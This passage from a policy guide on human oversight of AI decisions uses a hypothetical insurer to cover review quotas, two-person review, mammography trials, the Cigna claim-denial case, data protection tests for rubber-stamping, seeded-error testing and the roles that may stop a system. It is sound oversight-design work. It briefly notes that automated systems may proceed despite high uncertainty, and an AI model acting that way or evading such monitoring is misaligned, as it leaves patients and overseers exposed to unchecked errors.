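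The checklist doesn't specify how large the quota should be. In the insurer's case, six hours at 12 minutes per case gives each reviewer 30 cases. Counting expected minutes is fairer than counting cases, because a request for an experimental cancer drug could take 40 minutes and a duplicate claim two.

Managers may also start to treat the maximum as a target, so that a nurse who reviews 22 difficult files looks slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated income matching to send debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows the danger of such targets. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

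Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. They also recommend tracking how long requests wait and how many seeded errors reviewers catch. The insurer could use the catch rate to set its quota. If its reviewers caught 80% of seeded errors at 30 cases a day and only 60% at 40, it would have a strong argument for a quota of 30.

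On a day with 400 denials, the insurer needs 80 hours of review time and has 60. It could save time by dropping the approval checks, but a jump from 240 denials to 400 may mean that the system is malfunctioning, and approvals, usually four-fifths of its output, would then go unchecked when checking matters most. If the insurer keeps 20 approval checks, reviewers finish 280 denials and 120 wait until the next day. If denials then return to 240 a day, the backlog takes three more days to clear.

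Patients get no answer while their claims wait, so reviewers should take the urgent ones first. The insurer also needs to ensure that no timer releases the waiting letters automatically, since the least reviewed denials would then go out on the days when the system is most likely to be faulty. If the average stays above 280, the backlog will keep growing, and the insurer will have to hire people or stop using the system for part of the work.

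### Should the policy set a minimum time per case?

Some organisations would go beyond a quota and set a minimum time for each case, for example by disabling the "approve" button for the first minute. This is easy to set up and easy for auditors to check, and it protects a careful nurse from a manager who wants her to go faster.

The best argument against a fixed minimum review time is that some decisions take longer to check than others. The EDPS gives the example of a system that classifies photographs, where an operator can quickly confirm that a picture shows a person driving but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. A single minimum would be too long for the first task or too short for the second. A nurse who has to wait 12 minutes over an obvious duplicate also loses time she could have spent on the cancer drug. Nor does the minimum ensure that she reviews anything, since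 she can wait out the 12 minutes without opening the file.

A better rule sets the total review time for the whole workload and lets reviewers divide it. The insurer would employ enough people to allow an average of 12 minutes per denial, and a nurse could spend four minutes on one file and 30 on another. The 12-minute average should come from a trial in which reviewers took as long as they wanted and caught an acceptable share of the errors, and no manager could lower it without a new trial. A short delay on the button may still be worth having to prevent accidental approvals, but the insurer shouldn't offer it as proof that someone reviewed the file.

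### When two people must decide

The EDPS checklist also contains a "4 eyes principle", under which more than one person should independently oversee decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. Organisations should record how often the reviewers agree and have a documented way to break ties, with senior managers as the last resort.

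Read literally, this would cover all 240 denials, which would take 16 reviewers and leave nobody to check approvals. The insurer could instead reserve it for Level 4. If 24 of the denials concern urgent or life-sustaining treatment, reviewing those a second time would take just under five hours a day and cut the approvals reviewers can check from 60 to 36.

Breast cancer screening gives an idea of what the second person contributes, because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. The first radiologist alone caught 63.7% of cancers, while two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, caught 73.9% without raising more false alarms.

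That is a valuable improvement, but much smaller than you would expect from simple probability. The pair would have caught about 87% if the second radiologist was as good as the first, their mistakes were unrelated, and arbitration kept every cancer that either of them noticed. But some tumours are probably hard for anyone to see, and arbitration sometimes overrules the person who was right. An insurer whose nurses each catch 60% of wrongful denials therefore shouldn't expect two of them to catch 84%. It might gain more by pairing a nurse with a doctor, who would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

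The two reviewers must also work separately. If the second reviewer can see that the first confirmed the denial, she has to disagree with a colleague as well as the AI's output to reject it. When the two disagree, the denial should wait until a third person decides.

Adding a second reviewer is a poor way to fix a bad system. The EDPS warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has design faults, and that organisations shouldn't put it into production until they have dealt with those faults. If one in ten of its denials is wrong, the insurer should improve the system before paying for more reviewers.

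### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for matching review depth to risk comes from a trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination without AI. For the other half, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas in the images.

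*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported how many cancers were found and how many readings radiologists carried out.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
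| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% less reading and caught a larger share of the cancers. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

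However, the trial both reduced the number of readers for most women and gave the remaining readers help from the AI. The first change saved work, while the second may mainly explain the additional cancers detected. The results support the combination, but they can't show that risk-based depth of review would have worked as well without the highlighted images. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the researchers also noted that they had tested only one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

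Any threshold that decides whether a case gets one reader or two will leave some dangerous cases with only one. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked back at 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. An AI system gave 69 of them a score below 10, so under the Swedish rule only one radiologist would have read them. In 21 of those 69 cases, only one of the two original radiologists had selected the examination for further discussion. If a single reader had been chosen at random, about half of the 21 would have gone to the radiologist who missed the cancer. Missing about ten of 949 cancers may be acceptable given the time saved, but a screening programme should make that trade-off knowingly.

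The effect of using a score to set review depth can also change when the vendor updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for an older one. This update was an improvement, but the next might not be, and either kind changes which patients get two readers. An organisation that uses a score this way needs to retest the threshold after every update.

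The comparison with insurance is weakest where review is shallowest. At least one radiologist looked at every woman's images in the Swedish trial, whereas the insurer plans to release more than 90% of its approvals without any human review. The trial therefore provides evidence for choosing between one reviewer and two, but not between one and none. Radiologists also find out about many of the cancers they missed because the patients fall ill, but an insurer may never learn that a denial was wrong if the patient gives up.

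Claims also require a different kind of thinking. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that AI has improved doctors' performance in bounded detection tasks, such as finding a tumour in an image, but not in open-ended diagnostic reasoning. The paper found only one randomised trial of such reasoning. Finding the letter on page 31 resembles a detection task, while deciding whether surgery is medically necessary is closer to diagnostic reasoning.

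### AI as the first reviewer

In the Swedish trial, the AI examined every image first and determined how much human attention each one got. An insurer could similarly use a second AI system to check every claim and pass the doubtful ones to a nurse.

Other screening trials give this idea some support. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the prospective trial ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers detected by 4%. AI alone detected 2% fewer than two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The review also pooled three trials of AI-supported reading but advised against using the combined figure, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

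The objection is that the first reviewer's errors determine which errors people see. The EDPS cautions that automated systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities and may carry on even when they detect high uncertainty. Reid and colleagues warn that a second AI system may also share the first one's blind spots.

Another design avoids most of this problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as an extra reader. Two radiologists examined each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither had found anything. This worked better than two radiologists alone. The AI's mistakes couldn't reduce scrutiny because it could only add to it, but the radiologists saved no time.

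For denials, the insurer should follow this second design, since it has enough nurses to check every one. Approvals are different because most of them get no human review anyway, and a second AI system that picks out suspicious ones can hardly do worse than picking at random. Reid and colleagues similarly would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people anything irreversible, novel or high-impact, or anything the system has low confidence about.

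The second system could choose 24 of the 36 approvals that reviewers can check each day, with the other 12 drawn at random. If the 24 include six of the 19 wrongful approvals, reviewers see about nine times as many errors as they would in a random sample of 36. The random 12 let reviewers find errors that the second system misses. In this example they would find only about three a month this way, so the insurer would need several months to notice a gradual decline.

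### Matching depth to level

| Level | Minimum depth | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging only; users check facts that would cause harm if wrong | Internal memos; the coding agent's work in its test environment |
| 2 | Sampled checks afterwards, partly at random | Approved claims; changes to an internal reporting tool |
| 3 | A source check of every case before it takes effect; judging first in a random share | Routine denials |
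| 4 | Two people decide independently, and each judges first | Urgent denials; releases to the payment software |

Judging first has to be adapted somewhat at Level 4. Some of the sampled approvals should be urgent claims in the same queue, so that reviewers can't guess the recommendation. An engineer can't write her own version of every change to the payment software, but she can write down what the change should do and a test it must pass before she reads the agent's account of it.

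The insurer's clause on depth could read:

The risk level sets the minimum depth of review. Reviewers at Levels 3 and 4 work from the original records, and a summary written by an AI system does not count as an original record. Before confirming an output, they look for evidence against it. At Level 4, two people record their decisions separately, and if they disagree, the output does not take effect until a third person decides. An AI system may send any case to deeper review, but it may not reduce the review of a Level 3 or Level 4 case.

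A second clause should deal with capacity, because the first is worthless without enough reviewers:

Before launch and every quarter, the owner calculates how many cases the reviewers can check, using the time per case that the last test supported. Cases that require review before they take effect may use at most 90% of that capacity, which leaves the rest for samples and busy days. If more cases arrive than reviewers can check, cases wait and reviewers take the urgent ones first, while the owner slows the system, adds trained reviewers or withdraws the system from part of the work. Nobody may shorten reviews, stop the random sample or release unreviewed outputs to clear a backlog.

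The 90% is a starting point, which the insurer should adjust once it knows how much the number of denials varies from day to day. Its current plan uses 88%, with 216 routine denials reviewed once and 24 urgent ones reviewed twice. If a new contract doubled the number of claims, the insurer would have to hire 10 more reviewers before letting the AI handle the new customers' claims.

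## How to define, detect and ban rubber-stamping

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, the insurer that managed his company's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the letter. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that this doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. If she had spent eight hours a day for 20 days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

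The denials came from a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis codes and other criteria in Cigna's coverage policies, and sends claims that don't match to a medical director for sign-off. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing the same claims would have taken 60,000 hours at 12 minutes each, the time a source check takes in the hypothetical insurer's plan.

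Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna's medical directors saw no patient records. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor on signing off claims in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx was designed to speed up approvals, and that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It adds that they could overturn a denial on appeal if the patient or provider showed that the service was necessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

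Much of the dispute depends on what the doctors were supposed to decide. If they only had to confirm that a code was missing from a list, they didn't need the patient's file or much time, and they added little to what the software had already done. If they had to judge whether a patient needed the test, they had to consider the patient's circumstances. Patients told that their test was not medically necessary will probably assume that a doctor judged whether they needed it.

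Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs and the claim for unpaid benefits. He let the remaining plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members, and some of them could also pursue claims under California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, he found that treating a review as sufficient once a medical director "pushes the button" contradicted the plan's plain language. He was deciding only whether the complaint could proceed, so he made no finding about what the doctors did.

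The court has scheduled the case for trial on 30 November 2027. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. Twelve days later, the parties reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for class-action status and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond.

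### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

UK data protection law already has a test for rubber-stamping. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the ICO, involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningful involvement.

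The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May and said the responses would help it prepare the final version. An organisation quoting the guidance in its policy should check whether the final version has replaced the draft.

Many of the employers that the ICO spoke to about recruitment probably failed this test without realising it, because their hiring managers selected candidates by hand after looking at scores on a dashboard. In one of the ICO's examples, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The green candidates may still get a meaningful review.

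Employers can't count people's work in designing the system as human oversight either. Specialists who helped choose the scoring criteria did so before any candidate applied, so they couldn't change the result for a particular person.

UK law lets employers treat a decision as automated and apply the legal safeguards for such decisions, instead of adding a human review. This option is useful in an oversight policy too, because an organisation that can't provide real review doesn't have to pretend that it does. EU law is stricter. With some exceptions, the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a decision may be unlawful if its human review was only a rubber stamp.

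*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), describes in more detail what makes a review meaningful. It is a consultation document from March 2025, which the AP planned to revise later that year. It recommends that reviewers be able to consider facts the algorithm doesn't use. For example, an algorithm might flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for arriving late, while a reviewer could see that he had a dentist's appointment. It also recommends that organisations consider whether their reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm.

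Formal authority to disagree with a system may not be enough. The AP describes a manager who receives an automated warning about an employee and sees at once that the system has confused two people. She is allowed to disagree, but nobody has shown her how to correct the record.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations aren't law, and Privacy International's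 *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

### Five conditions and a definition

These authorities use different words, but together they support five conditions for a real review.

| Condition | How the insurer could fail it |
|---|---|
| Information | The nurse sees the system's summary but can't open the medical file |
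| Time | She has 90 seconds for a file that takes 12 minutes |
| Competence | She couldn't decide the claim without the system |
| Authority | She can confirm a denial alone but needs a manager's consent to reject one |
| Influence before the decision takes effect | The letter goes out at noon and she reviews the claim at three |

A review has to meet all five conditions. If the reporting on Cigna is accurate, its reviewers had competence, authority and influence, because they were qualified doctors who could refuse to sign a denial before it went out, but they lacked information and time.

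Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without a real assessment, or without a real ability to decide otherwise. A nurse who has enough time but confirms insurance denials without reading them is rubber-stamping in the first sense. A nurse who reads every page is still rubber-stamping, in the second sense, if her manager reverses all her objections. She may be doing her job well, and only the insurer can fix the problem.

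Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight in which reviewers can't, in practice, judge independently. They warn against confusing this with a good system whose outputs deserve approval. A policy therefore can't define rubber-stamping by how often reviewers agree with the AI.

### Why the override rate proves little by itself

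Many organisations will nevertheless look first at the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject, because they already have the data. The AP suggests it as a starting point for further investigation. It can't be much more than that, because it combines three different things:

Override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (share of outputs that are correct × share of those that reviewers wrongly reject)

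Suppose that reviewers check 1,000 denials and override 10 of them, a rate of 1%. At least three very different situations fit that result.

| Wrong denials | Wrong denials caught | Correct denials rejected by mistake | Wrong denials that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

A 1% override rate doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. The system might be wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 5% of the time, with reviewers catching a fifth of the errors. Reviewers could also produce the same rate by missing every error and overriding correct outputs, which makes the results worse.

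Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If it falls from 4% to 2% after a software update, the update may have halved the number of errors, or the reviewers may have started to trust the system too much. Setting a target makes the rate even harder to interpret, because a nurse who has to override at least 5% of denials can meet the target by overriding a few at random.

The override rate is much more informative when the insurer has an independent estimate of the error rate. Suppose doctors re-examine a random sample of denials without time pressure and find that 10% were wrong. If reviewers override only 1% of denials, they catch at most a tenth of the errors.

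Comparing reviewers can also help if the insurer assigns cases at random. Each of its nurses reviews about 480 denials a month. If one nurse overrides none while her colleagues override 5%, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show who is right, since her colleagues might be overriding correct denials, but it gives the insurer good reason to look at her cases and theirs.

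### How to measure detection with seeded errors

The AP compares the use of seeded errors, the known-wrong cases planted in the review queue, to mystery shopping, in which a company sends pretend customers to check its own service. The insurer could test its review of routine denials as follows:

1. Two doctors from outside the claims team write 30 cases about invented patients. One copies the mistaken denial of back surgery, with the physiotherapist's letter on page 31 of the file.
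2. The doctors agree on the right answer to each case before the test. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations using past cases establish the right answer with enough time and resources, and then see what reviewers catch under their normal workload.
3. Over a month, the insurer adds one or two of the cases a day to the ordinary queue. They look like any other claim, and reviewers have the usual time for them.
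4. Separate software holds the list of seeded cases and blocks any letter or payment that would result from them.
5. The doctors count an error as caught if the reviewer rejected the denial for a valid reason or referred it to someone else because of a relevant doubt.
6. The reviewer then learns that the case was a test and sees what was wrong with it.

If the reviewers catch 18 of the 30 errors, the measured detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. That range rules out both near-perfect review and almost complete rubber-stamping, but it is too wide to show whether reviewers catch half of the errors or 70%. If they caught 72 of 120 errors, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 51% to 68%. The insurer could reach 120 errors in four months by combining the monthly results, as long as neither the system nor the reviewers' work changed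 much in that time.

The test also has to count how many correct denials reviewers override, because a nurse who overrode every denial would catch all 30 seeded errors. To do this, the insurer can have the doctors re-examine a sample of real overrides or add invented cases in which the denial is correct.

The insurer can use the measured detection rate to estimate how many real errors get past its reviewers. Suppose the reviewers correctly reverse 12 real denials a day. If they catch 60% of errors, the system makes about 20 wrongful denials a day, and eight reach patients. Across the confidence interval for the detection rate, the number reaching patients ranges from about four to 16. The insurer could not make even this rough estimate from the override rate alone.

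It also assumes that the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. The insurer could make the seeded errors more realistic by basing them on wrongful denials that patients overturned on appeal, but it would still know little about the errors that patients never challenged.

Seeding can also change what it measures. If the system made only 1.2 wrongful denials a day, the seeded cases would more than double the number of errors in the queue, and reviewers might become more alert. They would probably review cases better during the test, which is good for patients, but the insurer couldn't assume they would do as well after the test ended.

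The method suits the coding agent less well. If engineers review 15 releases to the payment software in a month, 30 seeded releases would outnumber the real ones, and the engineers would soon realize they were being tested. Occasional exercises that replay past near misses would be more practical, although engineers who know they are in an exercise will probably review more carefully than usual.

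### The risks of planting errors

The most serious risk is that a seeded error affects a real patient. If the insurer alters a real claim to create a wrongful denial and the block fails, the patient will get the denial letter. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only where the test won't harm individuals or operators' performance. Claims from invented patients with no real address or bank account are much safer than altered claims. The insurer should check its outgoing letters against the list of seeded cases every day, and remove the invented claims from its statistics and any data used to train the system.

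If an error planted in the coding agent's work reached the live payment software, it could misdirect real transfers. Engineers should therefore review the faulty change in a copy of the software that can't reach live accounts. If the company can't build such a copy, it shouldn't plant the error.

Even a test that goes perfectly takes time from real patients. Thirty cases at 12 minutes each take six hours a month, which the insurer can spare for routine denials. For urgent denials, where an extra half hour may matter, the insurer could run the test only when no real case is waiting.

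People can also game the test. Reviewers may notice that the invented patients all attend the same hospital, or that their files have no coffee stains or crooked scans. A claims manager who is proud of her team might warn them when the test begins, or ask for easy cases if she helps write them. Someone outside her department should therefore write the cases, change them often and keep the list secret from her and the reviewers.

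Secrecy about testing can make reviewers feel that the company is trying to trap them. The AP warns that monitoring may make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. The insurer should tell its nurses that some cases are tests and how it will use the results, but not which cases are tests. It will also help if the nurses see the results lead to improvements in their work. For example, if most of them missed the letter on page 31 because the screen opens at the system's summary, the insurer should change the screen.

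### Time spent, bulk approvals and copied reasons

Thirty seeded cases are a tiny share of the 4,800 denials the insurer reviews each month. The review software can record how people handled the rest, and some patterns in those records are good reasons to investigate.

The time spent on a case is most informative when it is impossibly short. Nobody can open a 60-page medical file, find the relevant letter and compare it with the terms of cover in four seconds. A long time is much less informative, because the nurse may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. If 20 denials are confirmed in five seconds each and four take an hour each, the average is just over ten minutes. The insurer should look at individual cases and check whether the reviewer opened the file at all. It could use a trial to set its warning threshold, for example by flagging any review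 faster than 99% of the careful ones.

The ICO's example of the red and green candidates suggests another comparison, between review times for claims the system recommends approving and those it recommends denying. If reviewers spend three minutes on the first group and 20 seconds on the second, the average may look reasonable even though the patients who most need a review aren't getting one.

Bulk approval is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping. When one click confirms 50 denials, the record can't show 50 separate judgments. A reviewer may have read all 50 earlier and submitted them together, but then the software should have logged her opening each file. Bulk approval is also the easiest problem to prevent, because the insurer can remove the "approve all" button from the review screen. A company that provides that button for risky decisions has little reason to blame reviewers for using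 it.

Identical reasons are harder to interpret. If a nurse gives the same sentence for 200 denials, she may have stopped reading the files, or the insurer may have told her to use standard wording to keep patients' letters consistent. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that operators of high-stakes systems justify decisions in their own words, but varied wording is no longer good evidence of care, since a chatbot can produce 200 versions of a reason in seconds. A better rule would require the reviewer to cite a fact from the file and say where it appears. An auditor can look up "the physiotherapist's letter of 3 May, page 31" and check whether it supports the decision.

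All three signals are easy to monitor and cover every case, but none of them measures how many errors reviewers catch. A nurse could spend 12 minutes on a file, cite the right page and still misunderstand the terms of cover. The insurer should use the signals to choose which cases and teams to look into, and use seeded errors to test whether the review works.

### A prohibition that covers managers

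A ban that applies only to reviewers would miss many of the people responsible for rubber-stamping. The AP gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers might read every file carefully and still have little choice about the result. Managers can have the same effect by setting a quota that leaves 90 seconds per file, or by praising whoever has the shortest queue.

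The clause therefore needs to name what managers may not do as well as what reviewers may not do:

> Nobody may record an output as reviewed unless a reviewer assessed that case and was free to reject it. Reviewers may not confirm an output without opening the records that its risk level requires, confirm several Level 3 or Level 4 cases with one action, or give a reason that they have not checked against the case. Managers may not set a workload, deadline or target that leaves less time than the last test supported. They also may not tell reviewers how many outputs to confirm or reject, reward or penalise them for how often they agree with the system, withhold records they need, or warn them about seeded errors. A reviewer who cannot properly assess a case marks it "not reviewed" and says why, and the output does not take effect until someone has reviewed it.

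The last paragraph gives reviewers an honest alternative to rubber-stamping. Without it, a nurse with ten files left at the end of her shift can either confirm them unread or explain to her manager why she hasn't finished. If she can mark them "not reviewed", the insurer learns that its reviewers are short of time, and a sudden rise in such cases would be more informative than a month of perfect completion figures.

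Managers who object that they need productivity targets can still set them under this clause, as long as they fit the tested review time. Managers can also help a reviewer who really is slow, such as a nurse who takes twice as long as her colleagues on similar files. But they can't respond by making everyone else review faster than the evidence supports.

The ban on rubber-stamping shouldn't treat every automated decision as a violation. The insurer's policy allows most claim approvals to go out without a human check, which isn't rubber-stamping as long as the insurer records them as unreviewed. The insurer would violate the ban if it listed those approvals as reviewed or told a regulator that a nurse had looked at all of them.

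### Whether punishing reviewers backfires

Punishing reviewers for rubber-stamping can undermine the ban, because fear of punishment can make them more likely to follow the system. There are still reasons to punish it. A nurse who confirms denials without reading them can do serious harm to patients, and colleagues who do the work properly may reasonably resent it if nothing happens to her.

The AP cites research on Poland's public employment services, where staff could correct an algorithm's profiles of unemployed people. According to their handbook, the system recorded any change. One employee recalled a trainer warning against correcting profiles, because the ministry would check and staff would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. Agreeing with it was safer because nobody had to explain leaving a profile unchanged.

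An insurer that asks for a written reason only when a nurse overrides the system creates the same incentive to confirm. It should ask for equally detailed reasons for confirming and overriding, and examine samples of both. Nurses need protection from reprisal when they disagree in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Punishing people for missing seeded errors would make them too cautious. A nurse who might lose her bonus over a missed error will start rejecting anything doubtful, and the insurer will pay invalid claims or send far more cases to a second reviewer. The results are also much too uncertain to justify punishment. If 10 reviewers share 30 seeded errors equally, each gets three, and a nurse who normally catches 60% of errors has about a 35% chance of catching one or none of them. If all 10 reviewers were that accurate and the insurer punished anyone who caught one or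 none, it would on average punish three or four of them for bad luck.

The EDPS recommends that failures lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", beginning with a root cause analysis. If eight of the insurer's 10 nurses confirm denials without opening the file, the likely cause is the workload, the screen or the manager, and replacing the nurses won't help much. If only one nurse does so, and the others have the same cases and the same time, the insurer should talk to her. She may need training, or the file may take four minutes to load on her computer.

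Some people should still face consequences. The AP thinks that reviewers shouldn't be punished for a mistake, but that an organisation should be able to assess the quality of their work. A sensible policy would distinguish missing an error from knowingly making a false record. The insurer could retrain a nurse who overlooks a letter, and move her to other work if she keeps overlooking them. Discipline would be justified if she had time to read the file and falsely recorded that she had read it. It would also be justified for a manager who knew that the quota made review impossible but reported the cases as reviewed. The insurer should start with the manager, who had the power to change the quota.

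## Who reviews, and who may override or stop a system

The insurer can fairly discipline a manager for an impossible quota only if its policy put her in charge of the quota. The same applies to everyone else who works with the claims system, so the policy needs to define six roles and what each may decide.

| Role | At the insurer | May decide | Test of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow owner | Head of claims | Staffing and workload, within the tested review time | Runs a practice day without the system |
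| Reviewer | Nurse | Whether to confirm or reject an output, and whether to pause one type of denial | Decides claims without the system; catches seeded errors |
| Second reviewer | Doctor | The same case, independently | The same tests with harder claims |
| Holder of stop authority | Duty officer in the risk department | Whether to stop all or part of the system | Halts a copy of the system in a drill |
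| Policy owner | Head of risk | Risk levels, and how to read an unclear clause | Rates past workflows without seeing the original ratings |
| Accountable executive | Chief operating officer | Budget, and disputes over restarting a system | Explains the latest test results and the risks she accepted |

The executive decides how many nurses the insurer employs, so she is accountable for having enough of them, even if she never reads a claim. In its June draft, the FSB suggests that firms keep responsibility matrices, which show who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. The insurer's matrix should also name a deputy for every shift, so that someone with the authority to stop the coding agent is always available.

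A company with 12 employees can't fill six separate jobs, so one person will have to take several roles. But nobody can be the second reviewer of her own case, and the workflow owner shouldn't be the only person with stop authority, because she has the most to lose when the system stops.

### Overseeing cases, systems and the organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people study results over days or weeks and can retrain the system or redesign the work around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce laws and contracts. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects one report, a clinical safety officer notices a pattern of false alarms, and a compliance officer uses reports from patients to demand that the model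 be retrained.

A nurse at the insurer may notice that the system ignored one physiotherapist's letter, but sees too few cases to spot a wider pattern. An analyst may notice that denials of back surgery have risen by 40% since Tuesday's update, but has not seen the letter. They can identify the fault quickly only if the nurse's override reaches the analyst the same day.

The layers don't determine who may stop a system. In the paper's hiring example, the hiring manager may ignore the AI's score for one applicant, but only a technician or a compliance officer may stop the scoring module. In its air traffic control example, controllers and their supervisors may disable a malfunctioning system themselves. This difference is reasonable because aircraft may be minutes from a collision, while a job application can usually wait a day.

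Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people officially shared the oversight, so each might leave it to the other. Writing down roles can expose such gaps, but the researchers didn't measure whether closing them reduces harm.

### Monitoring by people who did not build the system

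The FSB's June draft recommends that staff who took no part in designing or developing a system monitor it after launch, to promote objectivity. A team that spent a year building the claims system will be tempted to blame a rise in denials on a change in the patients. Even a scrupulous team will tend to look for the failures it thought of during development, which it probably already tested for.

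But Gaube and colleagues use developers as their main example of people who carry out systemic oversight. There is a good argument for this too, since a developer may recognise within minutes that a hospital's new file format has hidden the physiotherapy letters, while an outsider could take a week to find out.

The insurer can get most of both advantages by dividing the work. The builders supply the data, diagnose faults and repair them. Someone else sets the warning thresholds before launch, sees the results at the same time as the builders, and decides whether they are acceptable. If the insurer bought the system, the manager who chose the vendor and promised savings should not make that decision either, since she has almost as much reason to defend the system as the people who built it.

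### Training and tests

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, describes an Austrian ruling on when a decision counts as solely automated. The controls that weighed against classifying a decision that way included training advisers to make independent assessments and having them discuss outcomes with the people affected. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to both reach a decision and explain it to a patient.

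The EDPS recommends a competency matrix that lists what each role requires. A nurse at the insurer would need clinical knowledge, familiarity with the terms of cover and an understanding of how the claims system tends to fail. Her training should include exercises based on real failures. The EDPS also recommends training senior managers in oversight and reconsidering the oversight procedure after every system update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

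ChatGPT's errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The policy should therefore require reviewers to pass a test, not just attend a course.

The EDPS suggests periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system. Twice a year, the insurer could give each nurse 20 past claims with the recommendation removed and compare her decisions with answers that two doctors had agreed on. A nurse who gets 16 right scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%, so the insurer shouldn't rank its nurses by these scores. Together, the 10 nurses decide 200 claims in each test, enough to notice if the team's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% over two years.

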